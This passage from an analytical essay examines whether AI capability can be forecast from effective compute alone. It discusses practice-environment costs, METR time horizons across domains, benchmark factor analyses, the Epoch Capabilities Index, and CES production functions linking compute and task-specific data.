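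Developers can also work around weak scoring. Mehta and colleagues split a vague judgement into specific checklist items, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a small language model to check open-ended science answers. According to Barber and Denain, when examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not, developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which needs only one good example of a task. Practice is therefore more expensive under the third premise but still possible, and someone still has to supply good examples of the task.

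### Time horizons in different domains

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

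A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was almost two years behind software. If computer use kept that pace after March 2025, its horizon would have grown about 27-fold by October 2026, from around two minutes to nearly an hour.

A shortage of practice may explain the gap, but METR mentions poor tools as another possible cause. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of everyday computer tasks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they can read a page's structure as text, so clicking probably isn't the whole explanation. Tasks that take people little time can also be hard for AI. Epoch AI's essay on the limits of time horizons notes that OSWorld tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, yet the best systems at the time completed little more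 than 40% of them.

The estimates are rough because METR had no detailed scores for some benchmarks and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equal growth rates may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Computer use could similarly advance quickly over one range of task lengths and slowly over another.

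METR still cites the 2025 comparison on its current page, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In a newer study of ordinary jobs, Mertens and colleagues found that AI did clearly worse on longer tasks in about half of the job families, while task length made no clear difference in the rest. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to many other kinds of work.

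Unlike the reversal between zebra puzzles and mathematics, these gaps are compatible with the exact claim about effective compute. But they mean that a forecaster can't apply the curve for software to office work.

### What environments cost and whether supply can keep up

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging app Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold. One founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Many of the interviewees build environments for a living, so they have an interest in presenting high-quality ones as scarce.

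Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over one year. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. Anson Ho writes in an essay on software progress for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic are both spending billions on data of all kinds, including environments.

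Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of the compute used for each task. At 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. Mechanize, which sells environments, uses this figure to argue that developers should pay more for them. The estimate depends on the token price, which may be well above what the tokens cost a large developer.

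If tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them, ignoring the cost of the environments they run in. By Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. Developers that can afford that much compute can probably afford more tasks too, so quality control looks like a tighter limit than money.

According to one 2025 forecast, RL was short of useful environments, but AI companies were adding them so quickly that RL would soon be able to use all the compute they had. The growth in spending fits that forecast, although Barber and Denain still describe environments as a key bottleneck. Even if overall supply catches up, particular tasks could still have too few environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that coding and mathematics problems are the most plentiful, and one founder said that mathematics tasks don't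 transfer as well to other abilities.

A stock of environments doesn't fit neatly into a software factor either. A developer accumulates environments gradually, just as it accumulates chips, and each environment adds mainly to the skills it exercises.

### The case that scale and generalisation are enough

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable model can handle a new task without practising it. The best evidence for this is probably the work of Mertens and colleagues. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on text tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. An answer counted as a success if a worker with relevant experience thought a manager would accept it without edits. The improvement was similar for short and long tasks. Developers are very unlikely to have built practice environments for most of the 6,000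 kinds of task in the study, so much of this progress must have come from more general improvements.

But newer models differ in data, methods and RL as well as compute. When Mertens and colleagues compared larger and smaller models, the larger ones had a clear advantage on short tasks but only a modest one on long tasks. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain why newer models are better at long tasks. The sample also makes generalisation more likely to appear, because it includes only tasks that have a substantial text component and that GPT-4 had judged suitable for AI help.

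RL experiments support a weaker version of the opposing view, in which practice on some tasks generalises to others. Mehta and colleagues trained a large open model on 1,000 tasks in their simulated shop. Its pass rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The largest outside gain was on another test of retail customer service, which required fairly little generalisation. Mehta and colleagues all work for Surge AI, which sells environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reported gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests after training in artificial tool environments, while scores in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose slightly.

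These gains make it less important to have an environment for every task, but they still come from training in environments. Scale and general training seem to be enough for much reading and writing work, and for the easier problems in mathematics and coding, because pretraining text covers them well. Practice matters more for operating unfamiliar software, for puzzles with unusual rules, and for office procedures in which a missed record spoils the result. A model whose training is varied enough may need little practice with a new office program. Negotiating a contract over several weeks is harder to train for, because few complete records are public, mathematics and code offer little relevant practice, and nobody may know for years whether the deal was good.

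## Whether AI ability varies along one dimension or several

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, and one score per model reproduces a large share of benchmark results. This seems to be evidence against the idea that models learn some skills mainly through practice, because they should then differ in what they are good at as well as in how good they are overall. But the pattern could mean either that every benchmark depends on the same ability or that developers have been improving many separate abilities at the same time.

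### How principal components work

Researchers often use principal component analysis to study whether AI ability varies along one dimension or several. They check whether a few weighted combinations of benchmark scores account for most of the differences between models. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
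| B | 25 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| D | 95 | 80 | 65 | 80 |

The first component is the combination of scores on which the models differ most, which here is the average. The second captures the largest remaining difference, which is whether a model is better at mathematics or reading. A and D score 15 points above their own averages in mathematics and 15 below in reading, while B and C do the reverse.

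To measure how much of the variation each component explains, we square the distance of every score from 50, the mean on each benchmark, and add up the squares. The total is 7,800. The average accounts for 6,000 of this, or 77%, and the contrast between mathematics and reading accounts for the other 23%.

Even if one component explains 77% of the variance, models may differ in more than one ability, because that component can still get the order of two particular models wrong. A beats B at mathematics and loses to it at reading. If those gaps are too large to be chance, no single number can determine both scores.

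The method can also find a second component when only one ability exists, because it assumes linear relationships, whereas benchmark scores usually follow S-shaped curves. If an easy benchmark levels off before a hard one starts to rise, no single weighted average of the scores will fit both, even if the same ability determines both.

### Each family has its own line

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 language models from 21 families. All were base models, which have only been pretrained. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. One component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and three explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics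 and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

Within each family, ability on the main component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The families had different lines, though:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the model's ability and C is its physical training compute. The slope θ is how much ability a model family gains as compute grows, and the intercept ν sets the height of the line. Each family has its own θ and ν for each component.

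Suppose that family P scores 40 with 10²² FLOP of training and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Family Q scores 45 with the same compute and gains 15 points for every tenfold increase. These numbers are also invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | P's score | Q's score | Compute P needs to match Q (FLOP) | Q's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40 | 45 | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2 |
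| 10²³ | 50 | 60 | 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 75 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 70 | 90 | 10²⁷ | 100 |

Equal compute gives unequal ability in every row. Q's line is both higher and steeper, so its multiplier grows with compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. A constant multiplier therefore can't describe Q's advantage, even though this example has only one kind of ability.

Ruan and colleagues convert a model's ability into effective compute, using Meta's Llama 2 family as the reference: the training compute Llama 2 would have needed to match that model. They calculate it separately for each task they want to predict, because the weights on the three components differ between tasks.

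Those weights can greatly change how much compute a model's improvement corresponds to. Suppose that ten times the compute gives the reference family 10 points of general ability but only 2 points of programming ability, and that a new model is 10 points better than one of the reference models in general ability and 6 points better in programming. On a task that needs only general ability, the reference model would need 10 times its compute to match the new model. On a task that needs only programming ability, it would need 1,000 times its compute, because gaining 6 points takes three tenfold increases. If there were only one ability, the weights would cancel out and the multiple would be the same for every task.

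Three components still make a useful summary. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of tasks that involve acting over many steps. They also predicted when larger models would master four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Their formulas, published in May 2024, remained accurate for later models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Predictions based on training compute were much less accurate, probably because a FLOP improves ability more in some model families than in others.

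But these predictions start from benchmark scores, so somebody has to train and test a model before its ability can go into the formula. A forecaster can extend the line of an existing family, but the slope and intercept of a new family are unknown until its developer has trained at least a few models.

### What a single index captures

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses one number where Ruan's team used three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the underlying formula:

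score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, not its compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model half a unit below it scores 27%.

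The formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, so it can put models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The team fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The single-number index predicts benchmark scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The index also tracks METR's time horizons: a straight line relating it to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, which by this line would multiply the time horizon by 7.6 a year.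 METR's horizons don't go into the index, so the match is some evidence that the index measures more than familiarity with its own benchmarks. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the index includes several coding tests.

The team calls the assumption that capability is a single number a simplification, and says a model can be better than another in one domain and worse in a second. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team treats this as weak evidence that the developers had different priorities. Epoch AI also warns users of the index that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field.

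In the same paper's measurements of real model families, ten times the compute added about 0.46 units of capability for LLaMA 2 but only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. At those rates, LLaMA 3.1 models would need nearly 50 times the compute to gain what LLaMA 2 models gained from ten times. Each family had only four models, and the team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, so the true gap may be smaller.

The team averaged these slopes for its main estimate of software progress. According to an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, methods that make the line steeper would add more capability at a large compute budget than at a small one, just as Q's lead over P grows from 5 points to 20. In forecasts where software improves rapidly while compute stays fixed, the gain would depend on how much compute the developer already had.

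### Why benchmarks rise together

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

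Unrelated skills could produce correlations that high. Suppose developers release several models a year for six years, and average scores in both coding and reading rise by 10 points a year. Individual models' scores vary around each year's averages with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently for each skill. The expected correlation between coding and reading is then about 0.74 across all six years, but zero among models released in the same year.

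Epoch AI cautions that its own figures have this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more easily between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that most of the agreement between benchmarks remains after accounting for release dates. Across the 19 models that had results on all five benchmarks he used, one component explained 90% of the variance, compared with typically 40–60% in human intelligence tests. He then subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, leaving how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. One component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

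Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group has four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change. With four models there can be at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. When he added the newer models to the older ones, the share stayed above 90%.

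Krakauer's evidence for specialisation beyond the common factor is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, but some of that follows from the arithmetic of removing it. The benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to nearly zero, and a higher remainder on one benchmark means lower remainders on others. The average correlation was −0.24, and five sets of pure noise treated in the same way would average about −0.25.

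Models that did unusually well at competition mathematics also tended to do well on graduate-level science questions, while those that did unusually well on GSM8K's simpler word problems tended to do well at coding. This could reflect two kinds of skill, but the word problems and the coding test were also easier than the other two tests. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, tests of similar difficulty could group together this way even with only one underlying ability.

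### Comparing models of the same size

Model size could also make scores on different benchmarks correlate, since larger models tend to do better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because early language models did worse on them than the average person. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. Some pairs of tasks were weakly correlated even before this adjustment, such as questions about sports and puzzles about who is lying, which had a correlation of only 0.11.

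A standard factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns thinks this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. He built an alternative that includes size explicitly and allows for S-shaped curves. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, reasoning that requires some understanding of meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

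The dominant factor seems to break up whether or not size is included. Kearns also fitted a version that allowed for S-shaped curves but left size out, and its three largest factors were almost the same as with size included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors in his preferred version rise with size, each starting to rise at a larger size than the one before. They could be separate abilities that all depend on scale, but the analysis can't establish whether a developer could improve one without the others. The new method predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better than Ruan's, but the difference could easily be chance.

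If effective compute determines ability, a larger training run should improve performance on every task, so a common factor that follows size is consistent with that view. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also consistent with it, because models of the same size can differ in training text and methods, and effective compute is supposed to include both. The low correlations between some tasks are harder to reconcile with it, unless they come from noisy tests or from tasks that become possible at different scales.

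### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities and the scores rise together.

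Subtracting the trend over time isn't enough to determine whether AI ability varies along one dimension or several. A developer with more money than its rivals can buy more compute, more text and more practice tasks for every skill, so its models will be ahead on most benchmarks in either case.

Comparing models whose developers have different priorities is more informative. The essay analyses benchmarks created since 2023, for models with at least eight scores. One component explained only about half the variance, much less than in Ruan's or Krakauer's data. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Its weights were positive for office tasks, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from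 OpenAI.

Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models in the analysis, which date from 2024 and 2025, were strong in those areas but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is roughly what we would expect if abilities were separate and depended on what developers chose to improve, though Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the nearest available data, so the exact size of both components is uncertain. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for separate abilities, since it would be wasteful if general improvement were enough.

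Experiments that change one model's training are better evidence still, because they don't depend on which models happen to exist. When Xi's team trained a model in one practice environment, little of the improvement carried over to the others, which is hard to explain if training can only raise one general ability. Other experiments found that training on coding also improved mathematics, so the view that abilities are completely separate is equally hard to defend.

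An August 2026 extension of the capabilities index includes human test-takers and uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that require taking actions, and older question-answering tests. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on the hardest science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single axis can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. The four-axis version was better than a one-axis version at predicting scores left out of the fit.

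That is good evidence against a single scale for people and AI models, but it doesn't refute a claim about AI training, since the human scores didn't come from training compute. It also doesn't settle how many axes AI ability has. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated fits produced the same four axes only after the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every axis and that newer models in a series usually improve. One of the axes consists mainly of old benchmarks that nobody had run on the latest models.

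### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

A common factor summarises only the tests used to calculate it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. It then tested ten leading models on tasks adapted from tests that psychologists use on people. In one task, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid opening boxes already shown to be empty.

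People who could see a record of their earlier moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. The AI models had the same kind of record, but their scores on the versions that used images ranged from 0 to 1. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the image, although the text gave no new information about the boxes. Scores on the new tasks correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, so the two partly measure the same thing. But a high score on the standard benchmarks did not guarantee success at a task that people find easy.

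The answer format also changed how models compared on the same puzzles. When models completed a pattern by choosing from eight options, Grok 4 Fast was right 69% of the time and GPT-5 54%. When they had to write the answer, Grok 4 Fast fell to 55.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. With 200 puzzles, GPT-5's 5-point lead on written answers could be chance, but the loss of Grok 4 Fast's 15-point lead probably isn't. Haznitrama and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning for Grok 4 Fast and left it on for GPT-5, so the models also differed in inference compute, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

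### Practising for the test

Preparation for benchmarks can distort estimates of both the number of dimensions and a model family's efficiency. A developer can train on the test task without using any of the test's questions, for example by giving a model thousands of other multiple-choice questions on the same school subjects. A family trained this way will score higher at the same training compute than an older family that wasn't, and a forecaster may attribute the whole difference to better software.

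*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) on this concern. They ask whether differences between families shrink once every model has had the same training on the test task. In the earlier example, P scored 40 and Q scored 45 with 10²² FLOP. If practice raised both to 48, Q's compute-equivalent gain at that scale would fall from 3.2 to 1, because its lead came entirely from preparation. Preparation would not explain the lead if Q stayed 5 points ahead.

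Giving every model equal practice on the tests could make ability look either more or less like a single dimension. If one developer has prepared its models for coding tests and another for mathematics tests, the models may rank differently on the two kinds of test only because of that preparation, and equal practice would remove the difference. But if every recent developer has prepared for all the popular benchmarks, the preparation itself makes benchmark scores rise together, and equal practice would weaken the common factor.

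The Rosetta Stone paper tried a rougher check that needed no new training. It compared nine recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ten that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. The check could also have missed much of the effect, because a developer can prepare for a benchmark without publishing its score, and practice for one coding test will probably help with others.

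## Capability as the product of several inputs with limited substitution

Training in one environment often does little to improve a model's performance in another, so forecasters may need to track the data for each kind of work as well as effective compute. Economists use production functions to describe how several inputs combine into one output, including how well one input can substitute for another. The view that compute is everything and the view that data is a hard limit correspond to special cases of the same function.

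### The CES function

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs and equal weights, the function is

C = (½X^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is capability at one kind of task, not compute. X is effective compute, and D is the amount of data relevant to the task, such as the number of different practice problems. X has to leave out any benefit from D, or the formula would count it twice. Both inputs start at 1, and the units of C are such that doubling both inputs doubles capability. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution:

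σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The lower σ is, the faster the scarce input gains in value as the other grows. When X and D are both 1, a little extra data is worth the same amount of extra effective compute. When X is 100 and D is still 1, that extra data is worth 10 times as much effective compute if σ is 2, 100 times as much if σ is 1, and 10,000 times as much if σ is 0.5.

The table shows capability when effective compute grows and data stays at 1.

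| σ | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 5,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If compute and data are perfect substitutes, capability is the average of the two, and enough compute can replace any amount of data. If they are needed in fixed proportions, capability equals the smaller input, so extra compute is useless without extra data. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, increasing compute alone can raise capability only up to a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the data never grows, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute slightly less than doubles capability. Davidson forecasts the same 10,000-fold gap between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating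 all of them.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.9 on compute and 0.1 on data, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2. Compute alone could therefore improve performance much more on a task that depends little on data.

For any one task, C is still a single number, but a forecaster can't calculate it from X alone, and each task has its own D.

### Why past growth doesn't reveal σ

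If effective compute and data both grow from 1 to 100, capability also grows from 1 to 100, whatever σ is. If the inputs keep any other constant ratio, capability still grows in proportion to them, though its level may be higher or lower. As in the earlier example of coding and reading skills, either input alone would then predict past capability perfectly.

If effective compute then rises to 10,000 while data stays at 100, extrapolating the old trend gives a capability of 10,000. The formula gives about 3,000 if σ is 2, 1,000 if σ is 1, and 198 if σ is 0.5. A forecaster could not have used the earlier record to choose between these figures.

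### Three models of limited substitution

In their model with data as a separate input, Cunningham and colleagues don't specify a formula for how data combines with the other inputs. They say that whether data becomes a bottleneck depends on how strongly the inputs complement one another. They cite Beren Millidge among those who think it might, but also cite an argument by Anson Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

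In the CES formula, the gain from a new method depends heavily on which input it multiplies. Suppose effective compute X is 100, D is 1 and σ is 0.5, so capability is 1.98. A method that multiplies effective compute by ten raises capability to only 1.998. A method that makes each practice problem worth ten, and so multiplies D by ten, raises it to about 18. A software factor that multiplies only compute can't describe the second method correctly.

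Limited substitution can also hold between algorithms and compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first formula is the usual assumption. The second is a deliberately extreme case in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T, because developers lack the compute to use them beyond that point. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 under either formula. Raising A again to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 under the first formula, but under the second it stays at 10,000 until compute grows.

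If A and T have always been equal, both formulas give T², so the historical record fits them equally well. A is usually measured by dividing capability by compute. Under the second formula, this measure equals T once A has passed T, so a forecaster would mistake growth in compute for progress in algorithms and expect that progress to continue after compute stopped growing.

The largest effects that Gundlach's team reports rest on long extrapolations, so they don't show that the first formula is wrong as conclusively as Cunningham and colleagues say. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also reports that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. A fixed multiple can't produce both figures. The second formula doesn't fit the evidence either, since most of the smaller improvements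 the team tested were worth about the same multiple at every scale.

Algorithmic efficiency can itself depend on several parts. Suppose training requires two processes, and the compute they use adds up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, then overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

With both at 1, A is ½. Making the second process ten times more efficient raises A to 0.91, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it infinitely efficient only doubles A, to 1. Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with σ = 0.5, which is why the gains match those in the table. If the second process had used 90% of the compute at the start, making it infinitely efficient would have given a tenfold gain.

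Cunningham and colleagues use this model to explain how AI progress could come in spurts. Researchers, or AI systems, may improve one part of training very quickly, after which the other part uses nearly all the compute. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

### Limited substitution in the scaling law

The Chinchilla formula already contains a value of σ for parameters and training text. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, treat the formula as an economist would treat a factory. They define a model's quality as 1 divided by the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss:

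quality = 1 / (A/N^α + B/D^β)

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are the Chinchilla constants. If α and β are equal, the combinations of N and D that give the same quality lie on a CES curve with ρ = −α, so σ is 1/(1 + α). If they differ slightly, σ at the best split of compute is 2/(2 + α + β). The original constants give 0.76, as Hao and Merrill report, and the corrected ones give 0.74. Defining quality differently would not change σ, because σ depends only on which combinations of inputs are equally good.

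A value below 1 implies a ceiling on quality, equivalent to the floor under the loss when text is scarce. In the earlier example of a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, a developer could also reach that floor by multiplying both the parameters and the text by about eight, which takes about 60 times the compute. Training on the original text with infinite compute would therefore give no lower a loss than training on about eight times the text with about 60 times the compute.

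Hao and Merrill then replace the Chinchilla formula with fixed proportions, which simplifies their calculations. This is reasonable for their purpose, since the firm in their model always keeps parameters and text in balance. But fixed proportions would exaggerate the effect of a text shortage, because no number of extra parameters could make up for losing even a little text.

The Chinchilla formula may understate the problem, because extra text helps larger models more than the formula allows, as Xu and colleagues found. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 404 training runs published by another team and 134 of their own. Increasing parameters and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Chinchilla formula was accurate where parameters and text were in balance, but its errors reached several percent where the two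 were furthest out of balance.

Their replacement raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Changing k alone doesn't change which combinations of parameters and text perform equally well. But fitting k to the runs changes α and β, and therefore σ. On the team's own runs, the constants give a σ of 0.75 under the Chinchilla formula and 0.60 under the new one. With these values, if a developer starts with a balanced model and can't get more text, making the model infinitely large helps as much as multiplying both inputs by about seven under the Chinchilla formula, but only by about 2.5 under the new one.

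The new formula predicted the team's three largest runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. It was only slightly more accurate on the largest runs in the other team's collection, where it also changed σ less, from 0.80 to 0.74. On the original Chinchilla runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate. Parameters and text are clearly imperfect substitutes in all of these experiments, but the value of σ depends on the formula, even for the same runs.

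### Estimates for other inputs

None of these figures is the σ between effective compute and task-relevant data. Training compute already depends on the number of tokens, and a developer can also spend compute on repeating text, which follows a separate scaling law.

Experiments with fine-tuning come closer, because their data is specific to a task. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) varied model size and the number of fine-tuning examples for translation and summarisation. A formula that multiplies the two effects predicted the results better than one that adds them:

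L = E + A/(N^α × D^β)

This formula has a σ of exactly 1, so a large enough model could make up for almost any shortage of examples. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the same kind of formula also worked best for systems that search for relevant passages of text.

These results favour the idea that scale can replace task data, but they don't rule out a ceiling. Almost any smooth formula looks multiplicative over a narrow enough range, and both papers fitted their formulas to a limited range of models and data. Pretraining text also covers translation and summarisation well, so the results might differ for tasks it covers less well.

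Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply a CES function directly to compute and data and set σ to about 0.83. At that value, in the equal-weight example with fixed data, a 100-fold increase in compute would raise capability about sixfold, and no increase in compute could raise it more than 32-fold. But they assume the value of 0.83, on the grounds that unlimited compute can't bring the loss down to its minimum when data is fixed. This is a good reason to choose a σ below 1, but it would support 0.5 equally well.

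*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) derives elasticities for pairs of inputs from a scaling law for computer-vision models. It also finds that increasing data, compute and parameters together by 1% usually improves performance by less than 1%. This second finding does not show how well one input can substitute for another, because returns can diminish even when inputs are perfect substitutes, and doubling all inputs can double the output even when they have to grow in fixed proportions.

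Economists also study whether researchers and computing power can replace each other in producing new ideas. The σ for that substitution affects how quickly effective compute (X) grows, whereas the σ in this section determines how much capability a given X and D produce. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the research σ at 2.58 under one set of assumptions and −0.10, effectively zero, under another. They had data from only four companies and warn that it is unreliable. Even a reliable estimate would not settle the question about capability, because if researchers could easily do without extra compute, effective compute would grow faster, but a shortage of practice data could still limit capability.

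### How to measure σ for capability

Measuring σ requires models with deliberately unbalanced training. A team could take base models trained with different amounts of effective compute, train each on a different number of practice tasks of one kind, such as spreadsheet work, and look for pairs of models that do equally well on new tasks. In the equal-weight example, suppose both inputs start at 1 and the team then halves the number of practice tasks. Restoring the original score would take 1.7 times as much effective compute if σ is 2 and twice as much if σ is 1, while no amount would be enough if σ is 0.5.

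The team only has to find models that tie, so it could use any test on which better models score higher. But it would learn very little from small changes in the inputs. Doubling effective compute with fixed data multiplies capability by 1.46 if σ is 2, 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide such differences.

Videau and colleagues found a way to cover the unbalanced cases with less compute. They varied the amount of text only for the smallest models, and model size only with the smallest amounts of text. On their own runs, this subset took about a fifth of the compute of the full grid. The new formula, fitted to this subset alone, predicted the three largest runs with an average error of 1.2%. The Chinchilla formula's error was 14.6%, so the method works only if the formula is right.

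A similar experiment with practice tasks would be harder. The team would have to find the best number of passes and settings for every combination, because the poor results of a badly trained model could be mistaken for a ceiling. It would also have to repeat the experiment for several kinds of work, because if σ or the weights differed between them, the same extra compute would make up for a shortage of practice in one but not in another.

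### When one number is accurate enough

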